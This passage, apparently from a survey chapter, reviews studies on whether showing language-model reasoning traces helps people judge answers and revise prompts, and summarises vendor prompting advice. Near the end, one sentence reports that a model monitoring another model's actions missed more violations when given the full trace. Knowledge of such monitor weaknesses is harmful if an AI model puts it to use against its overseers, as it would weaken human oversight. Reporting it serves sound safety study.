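Readers may treat the length of a trace as a similar cue, taking a long one as a sign that the model found the problem difficult or worked hard on it. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, a model learned to solve complicated mazes from examples written out by a search algorithm. It was then given open spaces without walls, which the algorithm would have solved with very little work. The model often wrote extremely long traces, and in many cases it reached its length limit before finishing. Length could look like a sign of difficulty on mazes like those in its training, but it was not a reliable sign on unfamiliar ones.

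Their position is more moderate than the title suggests. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people understand, but they think this may be an accident of training on human writing, and that further reinforcement learning might remove it. They want users to judge an answer by checking the answer itself.

The best reply concerns their claim about internal state. A model computes a new internal state from the text in every round, even though it carries no memory between rounds except through that text. If two earlier steps contradict each other, the new state may reflect the contradiction and make "wait" a likely next word. Something like this seems to have happened in R1's answer to the Python question described earlier, where the probe's prediction changed just as the difference between the two versions of Python appeared in the text.

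Du and colleagues provide broader support. They sorted steps by type and found that, in correct responses, steps dealing with uncertainty were among the most likely to matter, whether the model's long-reasoning mode was on or off. The maze experiment is weaker evidence about models that learn from ordinary writing. However, Kambhampati and colleagues also cite question-answering experiments in which models of this kind, from the Llama and Qwen families, often answered correctly after incorrect traces.

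Even so, readers can't rely on any particular "wait". The one after the $64 calculation depended on the opening words of the trace, and the vague self-check in the geometry problem changed nothing. Du and colleagues also measured whole steps, so the improvement in that problem may have come from finding the sign error rather than from expressing doubt. A "wait" is a reasonable hint about where to look, but the reader still has to check the reasoning that follows it.

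Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for tool calls, which products often display alongside the reasoning. The software that receives a search query or a command to edit a file must be able to interpret it, and the effects may be impossible to undo. If the display shows that a model searched for last year's tax rates, the user can compare that query with the year in the prompt, regardless of the reason given in the surrounding text.

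## Does seeing the trace help people judge the answer?

Judging a whole answer is harder than comparing a search query with the year in a prompt, which takes a few seconds. Seeing the trace may help people with one part of that judgment and hinder them in another.

Suppose a model writes "60 − 8 = 42" in the bakery problem and answers £84 instead of £104. Researchers can measure at least four things about a person who reads this trace. *Trust* is the person's willingness to rely on the model, which researchers measure with a questionnaire or by counting how often people accept its answers. *Task performance* is how often the person's own final answer is right (here, £104). *Error detection* is whether they notice the mistake and can point to the faulty step. *Calibration* is how well their confidence matches how often they are right.

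Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others. For example, if a trace leads people to accept more of a model's answers, they perform better when those answers are right and worse when the answers are wrong.

### Answer only, summary or full trace

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) measured trust, performance and calibration in one experiment. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. For each problem, participants had to consult an AI model in a chat window at least once, then choose their own answer and rate their confidence in it. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the rest saw the full trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer.

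The models got five of the ten problems right, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5. To score higher, participants had to overrule the model on some of the problems it got wrong.

| Average per person | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they believed they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
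| Trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

To compare effects on different scales, researchers often use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For problems solved with the full trace and with the answer only, it is

*d* = (5.46 − 6.18) / 1.34 = −0.54

By convention, a *d* of about 0.5 is a medium-sized effect. The summary group performed about as well as the answer-only group (*d* = −0.05). However, trust was higher in both groups that saw reasoning, by 0.26 standard deviations with the full trace and 0.30 with the summary. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any form of reasoning would improve performance, but neither did.

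All three groups overestimated how many problems they had solved, even though the researchers had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate. The overestimate was largest in the group that saw the full trace, because people in that group solved fewer problems and didn't notice. They believed they had solved 7.91, almost exactly the same as the answer-only group's estimate.

The confidence ratings for individual problems show the same thing. Fernandes and colleagues scored them with a standard measure of how good a forecast is:

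Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the squared difference between a person's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A person who is 80% confident gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is correct and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. The average scores were 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with the summary and 0.342 with the full trace. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, which is better than all three groups' averages.

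People were only about 5 to 7 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and seeing the reasoning didn't measurably widen that gap. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

### What the full-trace result can't show

The full-trace group also used a different model from the other two groups. Its traces came from gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't release the raw traces of GPT-5, which the other groups used. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the models may still have differed in their style and in how convincing their mistakes were.

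The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's answer, and could respond to a problem without pressing it, while the other groups saw the answer automatically. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people by giving them a chance to form their own view first, so the harm from full traces may be larger than it looks. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The button may instead have led people to guess the model's answer from a long and confusing text.

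Both differences apply to every participant who saw a full trace, so we can't tell how much of the 0.7-problem drop was due to the trace itself. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing anything. It supports the narrower conclusion that a summary makes people trust the model more without making them better at the task.

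Even this may not apply to easier work, because the models were wrong on half the problems, far more often than most people would tolerate in a product. With a model that is right 95% of the time, extra trust would do less harm and might even help. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the model's help was worth having.

Participants' descriptions suggest why the reasoning had so little effect. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took their answers from the model, and 21% said they worked out an answer first, then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person effectively requested a summary by asking the model to "dumb it down".

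### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

The bakery customer knew about the next morning's sales, which the model did not. People revising a prompt often have knowledge the model lacks, and the trace is supposed to help them notice what is missing. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after they see a model's reasoning.

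They had 752 people play hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5, and a hidden rule made candidates more likely to count as good hires the higher their weighted total:

total = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience. For the next 20 they also saw personality fit, the most important rating. The researchers never gave the model this rating, and they told participants so.

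In an invented example, one candidate has ratings of 5 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit, for a weighted total of 5 + 4.8 + 1.5 = 11.3. Another has ratings of 3, 3 and 5, for a total of 3 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 14.1. The second candidate is the better hire, but the first leads by 9.8 to 6.6 on education and experience alone. A model without the personality rating would rank the wrong candidate first, and a participant who had that rating should overrule the model.

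Participants first decided on their own, then saw the model's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for every correct choice. The recommendation came with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, depending on the group.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
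| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone relied on the model less once they had information it lacked, but people who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning had no clear effect on how often they agreed with the model.

"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for a loss of two or three percentage points, since all the groups gained a lot from the extra rating. Part of that loss may also reflect a higher starting point. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the model and the participants had the same information and following the model was usually sensible, so people who saw reasoning had less left to gain. The agreement figures are better evidence of overreliance, because people who saw reasoning sided with the model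 more often even when they knew what it was missing.

The reasoning in this experiment was also tidier than a raw trace. The researchers used a prompt to turn Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning into a streamlined version with three lines of argument, all leading to the recommendation. The brief version kept only the first. A raw trace might contain doubts, contradictions and abandoned attempts, some of which might make readers more cautious. The results are therefore most relevant to the polished summaries that many products display.

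The small extra pull towards the model's answer matters for someone revising a prompt. The next prompt should include the fact the model lacks, but a reader persuaded by the reasoning has less reason to add it.

### Confident, expert and caring words

Readers respond to mistakes in the reasoning, at least when the reasoning is short. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each asked a chatbot six factual questions and decided whether to accept its answers. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot correctly answered no, and its reasoning either placed the city in Florida or claimed that it was in California but still reached the same conclusion.

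The researchers also varied the last sentence of the reasoning. It expressed confidence, expressed doubt, or was missing.

| What participants saw | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| A closing sentence expressing confidence | 96% |
| No closing sentence | 91% |
| A closing sentence expressing doubt | 84% |

Changing the closing sentence from doubtful to confident raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, while replacing flawed reasoning with correct reasoning raised it by 8. The closing sentence contained no evidence about the question, and because the researchers had assigned it, it didn't reflect the model's actual confidence either. Stated doubt could still be useful in a real product, but only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong.

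People who accept fewer answers after seeing flawed reasoning don't always judge the answers better. The answer about Miami was right in both versions, so a participant who rejected it because of the mistake about California would have been wrong. Some participants said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary even when the answer seemed right.

Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay, and only when the user clicked a button. But with 22 or 23 people per format, they could easily have missed a modest difference. All participants could see the reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether people judge answers better with it than without it.

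Text can also raise trust when it has no connection to the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Some participants saw a panel with the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before its advice appeared. This text contained a promise of either empathy or expert guidance. The other participants saw no thinking.

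The researchers had GPT-4o write the "thinking" and the advice in response to separate prompts, so the "thinking" was not a chain of thought in the usual sense. The advice prompt was the same for every group. When one participant felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents, the panel included a promise of "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", and the chatbot then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits.

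People who saw the expert version rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no thinking. The supportive version raised ratings of emotional responsiveness from 35.2 to 49.1, and of warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of competence didn't differ significantly, although many people praised the expert version's competence in their comments. One participant said the displayed thoughts confirmed that the chatbot was drawing on sources it considered reliable, although the experiment hadn't given it any sources.

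The five-second pause may account for part of the effect, because the group that saw no thinking had no pause, and several people took the wait as a sign of care. The wording mattered too, since the supportive version scored about 10 points higher than the expert version for emotional responsiveness after the same pause. But the supportive version also disappointed some readers, who had expected the advice itself to be warmer, and others found its sympathy fake or patronising.

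### Which format makes mistakes easiest to find?

Two experiments on error detection seem to disagree about plain step-by-step text. In one it did worst, and in the other it did best.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to GSM8K word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in a single format, judged whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't. One format was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the same steps as text revealed one step at a time, as simple program code, or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities. All three also had buttons for moving through the solution, a short list of the key numbers from the problem, and a separate colour for each quantity.

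| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any format. If *c* is the share of correct solutions that a student accepts and *d* is the share of faulty ones that the student rejects, then

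share of correct verdicts = (*c* + 9*d*) / 10

If 90% of the solutions are faulty, a student who accepts every correct solution and rejects 70% of the faulty ones judges 73% of all solutions correctly. A student who accepts only 20% of the correct solutions and rejects 93% of the faulty ones scores higher, at about 86%, but can hardly tell good solutions from bad. If half the solutions were faulty, the first student would score 85% and the second 56.5%. A format that simply made people more suspicious could therefore have raised the scores in this experiment.

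The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence. A student who rejected every solution would still have had to find the faulty step among four to seven, and blind guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time. On this measure, students did 19 percentage points better with the diagram than with plain text.

Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004). Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between formats do have different values, and they show a significant advantage for all three interactive formats in verdicts and faulty steps, but not in time.

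Lim and colleagues, whose participants disagreed about which steps were important, also tested whether people could spot mistakes. Each of their 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats. The researchers had inserted a mistake into some of the versions, and the others were correct. A *false alarm* is a report of a mistake in a correct version.

| Format | Faulty step identified | False alarms | People who liked it best |
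|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Split into smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| Majority result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| General template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred the planned format even though they checked plain reasoning better. But the preference was only 13 people to 11, which could easily be chance. Participants also chose plain reasoning most often as the format in which steps were easy to understand and errors easy to detect, so they did notice its advantages. Their clearest misjudgement was about which format was best for locating errors. Thirteen people chose the format with smaller problems and 10 chose plain reasoning, which did slightly better.

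The false-alarm rates also rest on few judgements. Two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24 would give the lowest and highest percentages in the table. The differences in finding the faulty step are much larger, so it seems safe to say that plain reasoning was easier to check than a plan or a template, but not that it caused fewer false alarms than the other formats.

### Why the two results differ

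The results differ mainly because the researchers changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and changed how the screen presented them. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so GPT-5 wrote a different chain of reasoning each time. None of their formats had the coloured quantities or the list of key figures. Plain text can be easier to check than a plan or template, and colours and a button for the next step can make it easier still.

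The extra help in the interactive formats may matter more than the diagram or the code. Suppose a solution to the bakery problem uses 15 rolls per tray instead of 12. A list beside the solution that says "rolls per tray: 12" makes the mistake easy to see. Zhou and colleagues gave this list to all three interactive groups but not to the plain-text group, so their study can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the layout. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from each other, which fits the idea that their shared features produced most of the benefit.

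People found many more mistakes in plain text in the smaller study (95.5% compared with 66.1%), probably because the tasks differed. Lim and colleagues' participants saw the same problem six times, so a number that appeared in only one version would stand out. Lim and colleagues also used only two kinds of mistakes, wrong calculations and false premises. Zhou and colleagues used nine, including missing steps, which are harder to point to because they aren't on the page.

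Neither experiment provides much evidence about the raw trace of a reasoning model. The solutions in both had only a few steps, whereas the decisive correction in the geometry trace described earlier came at step 305. Colours and buttons might help more with a text of that length, or they might make little difference if people give up before they reach the mistake. Tools that also let the reader correct a step raise further questions, because the correction changes what the model does next.

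### Fluency and effort

Researchers offer two main explanations for why a trace can raise trust without improving judgement. One is *fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in a text. A well-organised argument is easy to read and feels as if it makes sense, and readers take that feeling as a sign that they understand the problem or that the answer is right. They then see less reason to check the answer. Fernandes and colleagues connect this to work by Fisher and Oppenheimer, who found that outside help can leave people overconfident in their own abilities.

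Fernandes and colleagues looked for this process in their data. Participants who saw reasoning found the system more interesting and exciting, by about 0.45 standard deviations. People who enjoyed the system more also overestimated their scores more, by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of enjoyment. Trust didn't predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.15 gives an estimated effect through enjoyment of about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 0.14 of a problem out of ten.

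This is weak support for the fluency explanation. The researchers measured enjoyment, which is not the same as ease of reading, and they measured it after the task, so people who believed they had done well may have rated the system more generously. The groups that saw reasoning also didn't estimate their own scores significantly higher than the answer-only group, which is hard to reconcile with a strong illusion of understanding. The experiments that varied the wording directly are more persuasive. A sentence of unjustified confidence in the fact-checking study and a promise of expertise in the chatbot study both raised trust, although neither gave readers a reason to think the answer was better.

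The other explanation is *effort*. Checking "60 − 8 = 42" takes a moment, but checking a trace of several pages could take longer than solving the problem from scratch. People may reasonably decide not to check, especially when the answer is probably right. They then accept or reject the answer on some other basis, such as how thorough the trace looks.

Researchers disagree about what this explanation predicts for long traces. Fernandes and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues for the claim that effortful explanations should reduce overreliance, and they treat their own results as evidence against it. Lim and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that people check an answer only when doing so takes little enough effort. On the second reading, the poor performance with full traces is expected, because checking an answer takes more effort when the trace is long.

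The second reading fits the rest of the data better. Participants who saw full traces rated their workload at 45 out of 100, hardly more than the 44 reported by people who saw only answers. If they had checked the long traces carefully, they would probably have found the task harder. Fernandes and colleagues quote one participant who found the responses "so incredibly long" that reading them carefully would have taken too much time. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people found more mistakes when they had features designed to make checking easier.

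Effort can't explain everything, though, because the brief reasoning in the hiring experiment was short enough to read and evaluate, yet it increased agreement with the model about as much as the extensive reasoning did. Fluency, or simply the presence of a reason, seems a better explanation there.

AI reviewers may have a related weakness. Exame (2026) reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model checking another model's actions missed 51% of violations when it received the full trace and 19% when it didn't.

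Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before they see the model's, so that they have something to compare the trace with. Participants who already worked this way said they used the comparison to decide when to disagree. One wrote that "if I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer". But a persuasive trace can still influence people who answer first. Everyone in the hiring experiment made an independent decision before seeing the model's reasoning, and the reasoning still drew them towards the model's answer. Answering first may well help, but neither experiment tested this by comparing people who had to do it with people who didn't.

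## How do people change their prompts after reading a trace?

Participants in those experiments stopped after accepting or rejecting an answer. A person revising a prompt runs the model again, so they can also check whether the new answer is better.

### The revision cycle

The user notices something in the trace, guesses what caused it, revises the prompt, runs it again and compares the two results.

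People usually turn to the trace because the model gave a bad answer. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) recommends starting where the failure is most visible and leaving its root cause for later. For models that use tools, it recommends logging the tool calls and reasoning, then splitting the log into small units so that recurring failures are easier to spot. A strange assumption in one trace out of twenty may be an accident, but if it appears in fifteen, something in the prompt probably encourages it.

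Guessing the cause is the least certain step, since a trace can omit the part of the prompt that changed the answer. Users can test a guess by changing only the part they suspect. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) describes developers doing this by altering or removing parts of a prompt one at a time. If a user rewrites three sentences at once and the answer improves, they won't know which change helped.

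The comparison is also hard because the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Promptware Engineering* therefore proposes that developers work in "prompt debugging sessions", in which they record each version of the prompt and keep everything else fixed. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), developers who maintained prompts inside software wanted to see what had improved and what had got worse after a change. They had to look for the differences by hand, and one said it was unclear "if [the change] had any impact".

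### Two rounds with a dinner bill

Here is an invented example. A user writes: "Five of us went out for dinner. The bill was £180 and the wine was £60. Tom didn't drink. How much does each of us owe?" The model answers that Tom owes £36 and the others owe £51 each. Its trace contains this line:

> The bill was £180 and the wine was £60, so I'll treat the wine as an extra and the total as £240.

The user knows that the restaurant charged £180 in all. They could have noticed the problem without the trace, because £36 plus four times £51 is £240. But the trace shows where the extra £60 came from. Someone who saw only the answer might have told the model to check its arithmetic, which was already correct.

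The user changes the second sentence to "The bill was £180, including £60 for wine." The model now divides £120 of food by five, which is £24 each, and £60 of wine by four, which is £15 each. Tom owes £24 and the others owe £39, for a total of £180. The new trace also contains this line:

> The question doesn't mention a tip, so I'll leave it out.

In fact, one member of the group paid an £18 tip in cash. This time the user couldn't tell from the answer that anything was missing, because the amounts added up to the bill. The user adds, "We also left an £18 tip, which we want to split equally." That comes to £3.60 each, so Tom owes £27.60 and the others owe £42.60 each, for a total of £198.

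The first revision corrected an assumption and the second supplied a missing fact. Neither told the model how to do the calculation. The user changed one thing at a time and could check each result against a known total. A request for a more persuasive cover letter has no equivalent check.

### Common findings and the usual revisions

| What the reader finds | How it may look in the trace | Usual revision |
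|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The model notes a gap or guesses a value | Add the fact |
| A misread instruction | The model restates the task wrongly | Reword that instruction |
| Two instructions in conflict | The model goes back and forth between two rules | Remove one rule, or state which takes priority |
| An unwanted assumption | "I'll treat the wine as an extra" | State the correct assumption |
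| Needless length | The model repeats checks or searches | Remove demands for thoroughness, set a stopping point or lower the reasoning effort |

These pairs come mostly from the kinds of examples that companies give developers, not from a count of what users do.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes an example of a prompt with conflicting instructions, written for an assistant that books medical appointments. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile such instructions rather than picking one at random. One rule in the prompt forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, while another tells the assistant to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. The prompt also tells the assistant to look up a patient's profile before doing anything else, but to direct emergencies to 911 immediately. OpenAI's revision exempts emergencies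 from the lookup rule.

Each of these rules looks sensible by itself, so an author can easily miss the conflict when rereading a long prompt. A trace that keeps returning to the same two rules would point to the conflict. But a developer who sees only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning could still miss it if the summary leaves it out.

A trace can be needlessly long because of an instruction written for an older model. The code editor Cursor's prompt included the instruction "Be THOROUGH when gathering information". This helped earlier models, but on small tasks it often made GPT-5 search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor softened the wording, and OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that the model then made better decisions about when to search. Cursor's developers could spot the problem from the tool calls alone, which a product can show even when it hides the reasoning.

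Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasons at great length, so Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction to choose one approach and reconsider it only if new information contradicts the reasoning. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic recommends deleting old instructions to verify answers, because the model already checks its own work and these instructions can make it check too much.

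An instruction to stop reconsidering can shorten a trace, but it could also remove a useful correction along with the repetition. The user needs to check that the answers are still right as well as faster.

### What the companies advise

In the November 2025 version of its guide to extended thinking, Anthropic advised developers to start with general instructions, read Claude's thinking, and then add more specific instructions to steer it. For a mathematics problem, Anthropic preferred asking Claude to think thoroughly and consider several approaches over giving it a numbered list of steps such as "identify the variables", "set up the equation" and "solve for x", arguing that the model may find a better approach than a person would prescribe.

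Anthropic was similarly cautious about sample reasoning. If a developer includes a solved problem and its reasoning in the prompt, Claude tends to reason in a similar way on the next problem. Anthropic advised trying without such samples first and adding them only if necessary. It didn't give a reason, but a model that copies a method may use it where another would work better. For example, Anthropic's sample finds 15% of 80 by converting the percentage to a decimal, but halving 80 is a simpler way to find 50% of it.

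The company also warned that debugging from Claude's thinking is "not always perfectly reliable". It advised against pasting the thinking back into the next prompt, because this doesn't improve results and may make them worse. The user in the dinner example was therefore right to state that the bill includes the wine instead of pasting back the trace with a correction.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* no longer tells developers to read the thinking and revise their prompts based on it. It still favours general instructions over step-by-step plans, and it now recommends sample reasoning without the earlier caution. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission, but one likely reason is that its recent models hide their reasoning by default.

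Google still recommends reading the reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* tells developers to start with a simple prompt, observe the model's first thoughts, and add explicit steps if the result is wrong. If the reasoning shows that Gemini misunderstood one step of a complex instruction, the guide recommends clarifying that step. Google's *Gemini thinking* gives similar advice to developers using the API, who see summaries instead of raw reasoning.

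However, Google's examples don't show the method working. Google Cloud illustrates a misunderstood step with a prompt that asks Gemini to summarise an article, translate the summary into Spanish and list its key entities. The trace restates all three steps correctly, so there is no misunderstanding to fix. Another example corrects a plant identification by adding that the previous response considered only habitat and that the model should consider the plant's form. A developer could have written that correction after reading the answer alone.

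OpenAI also recommends starting with general instructions. The Decoder reported that the company advised developers to give its o-series reasoning models high-level guidance and avoid the phrase "think step by step", because the models already reason that way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model find an efficient route.

OpenAI differs from Google in what it tells developers to look at before revising. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and running the same tests after each change. In some of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation) raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI cautions that these figures only indicate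 a direction. The tests were also of shorter prompts, not of ways to find what to change, so they don't show whether reading a trace is useful.

A trace may suggest which instruction to remove, and repeated tests can show whether removing it helped. The tests matter more because they can expose a bad guess. Anthropic and Google give no test results for prompts revised from a trace, so this part of their advice rests on their experience with their own models.

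### How experienced readers look for mistakes

Before building a diagnostic tool, *When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine heavy users of reasoning models, most of them students, researchers or engineers. Eight said that they sometimes or often read traces. Each participant studied one trace with errors in it and tried to find the faulty steps and what had caused them.

The participants started by checking different things. One checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. These habits suit different problems, since reading the plan may catch a misread instruction early, but an assumption like the one about the wine could appear anywhere in the trace.

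Long traces made it hard to keep the whole argument in mind, and several participants wanted a summary or markers for the important assumptions and turning points. Self-corrections caused a separate problem, because when a model calculates a total, tries another method and then returns to the first, the reader has to work out which total the conclusion uses. Four of the nine participants said they couldn't follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions.

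Participants checked a step by searching the web or comparing it with what they already knew. Such checks can show that a claim is false, but not which part of the prompt led to it. The survey is very small, and the researchers deliberately recruited experienced users. The survey shows problems that even those users had, but not how common each habit is among people generally.

### ReasonDiag

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks possible errors in a trace. It splits the trace into sentences and uses an AI model to work out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. It translates logical steps into formulas and has another program check whether the conclusion follows. A diagram shows how a suspected error affects later steps.

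The researchers tested the tool on 13 traces, which contained 1,171 checkable sentences. They used two main measures:

recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

precision = real errors flagged / all sentences flagged

They also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when recall and precision are both high. The table gives averages over the 13 traces.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
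|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, asked whether each sentence was wrong | 65.8% | 43.2% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, with a prompt adapted from one for judging whole sections | 4.1% | 5.1% | 0.044 |

At these rates, in a trace with 10 faulty sentences, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. The simpler GPT-5 prompt would flag about 15, 6 or 7 of them correctly. ReasonDiag's recall was higher than the simpler prompt's on 7 of the 13 traces, equal on 3 and lower on 3.

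Across all the traces, 44.48% of the false alarms came from early mistakes by ReasonDiag that spread to later steps. One trace contained a general claim about sums of consecutive integers. The tool's web search found a related but different claim, treated it as a contradiction and marked the original as false. The tool then flagged 18 consecutive steps.

The researchers argue that finding more errors is worth the false alarms, because users have to search the whole trace for a missed error but only have to check a false alarm. This is reasonable if checking is quick, but survey participants found it difficult, and a person who believes a false alarm may rewrite a part of the prompt that was working.

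Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes and rated its help in locating faulty steps at 6.25 out of 7. The researchers claim that it helps more than reading plain text, but everyone used the tool, so the sessions can't show this. Participants could usually diagnose a factual error at once from the evidence on the screen, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. Some participants complained that the tool only marks an error "but does not resolve it".

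Two cases from these sessions show why finding a mistake may not be enough to revise a prompt. In the first, a mathematics student traced a wrong answer back through a 97-step trace to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but hadn't reduced the digit there. Nothing in the prompt seems to have caused this slip, so rewording the problem might not help. The student might do better to run the same prompt again or have the model use a calculator.

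The second case was a question about baseball statistics from 1977. DeepSeek-R1 recalled some figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then treated them as established in later steps without checking. Here the trace does suggest a revision, such as putting the correct statistics in the prompt or giving the model access to a search tool. The researchers didn't ask participants to revise either prompt, so the study measures how people diagnose errors, not whether the diagnosis leads to a better answer.

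### What programmers do with coding agents

There is more evidence about programmers who use coding agents (AI systems that can read files, run commands and edit code). These agents usually show their reasoning mixed with a list of actions, and programmers often send them several instructions in one session.

In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), researchers observed developers using an agent on 33 software issues. The developers could watch the agent's searches, commands and edits as they happened, which was usually enough for them to understand how it had gathered its information. They went back to review how it had done so for only 7% of its responses. On 21 of the 33 issues, they also tested or debugged the code themselves.

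Surveys suggest that many developers revise their instructions while the agent is still working. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened mainly when the agent departed from their intent, went beyond the task or took the wrong direction. These could be cases of what the table above calls misread instructions or unwanted assumptions. But the figures are self-reported, and developers could as easily have been reacting to an unexpected file edit as to a line of reasoning.

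*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. They might have given a new instruction because of the agent's reasoning, a failed test or a change of mind.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines prompts with video of the developer's activity and the developer's own explanations, because a prompt shows only what a developer asked for, and time spent looking at code doesn't show why they read it or whether they understood it. The same combination could show whether a line in a trace led to a particular revision.

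When developers find a recurring problem, some write a standing rule so that they don't have to correct it every time. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 18 survey respondents and 3 observed developers used standing rules. Two of the observed developers used them to correct the agent's behaviour, while others used them for general guidance or project requirements. One participant described learning to prompt as "trial and error". Developers often mixed several strategies, which makes it difficult to tell which strategies worked.

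These studies show that programmers watch agents and revise their instructions, but they provide little evidence that reading the reasoning makes the revisions better. A direct test would give two groups the same failing prompt, show the trace to only one group, and run everyone's revised prompts many times. No such experiment seems to have been published. The case for revising prompts from a trace rests mainly on companies' advice, small studies of diagnosis and individual examples.

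Reading a trace with a mistake in it may also leave a person unsure what to do. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), participants could edit a model's reasoning steps directly, but one participant said "I don't know where to start" when given only the ordinary text.

Some researchers have automated both the reading of traces and the revision of prompts. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes GEPA, a method that repeatedly examines a model's runs and revises the prompt. Another method compares a successful trace with a failed one for the same input and turns the differences into rules for the prompt. A person can do the same by running a prompt several times and comparing a good trace with a bad one, since anything that appears in both is less likely to explain the failure. The resulting rules may not last, because prompts that software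 has tuned for one model often work less well on a new one.

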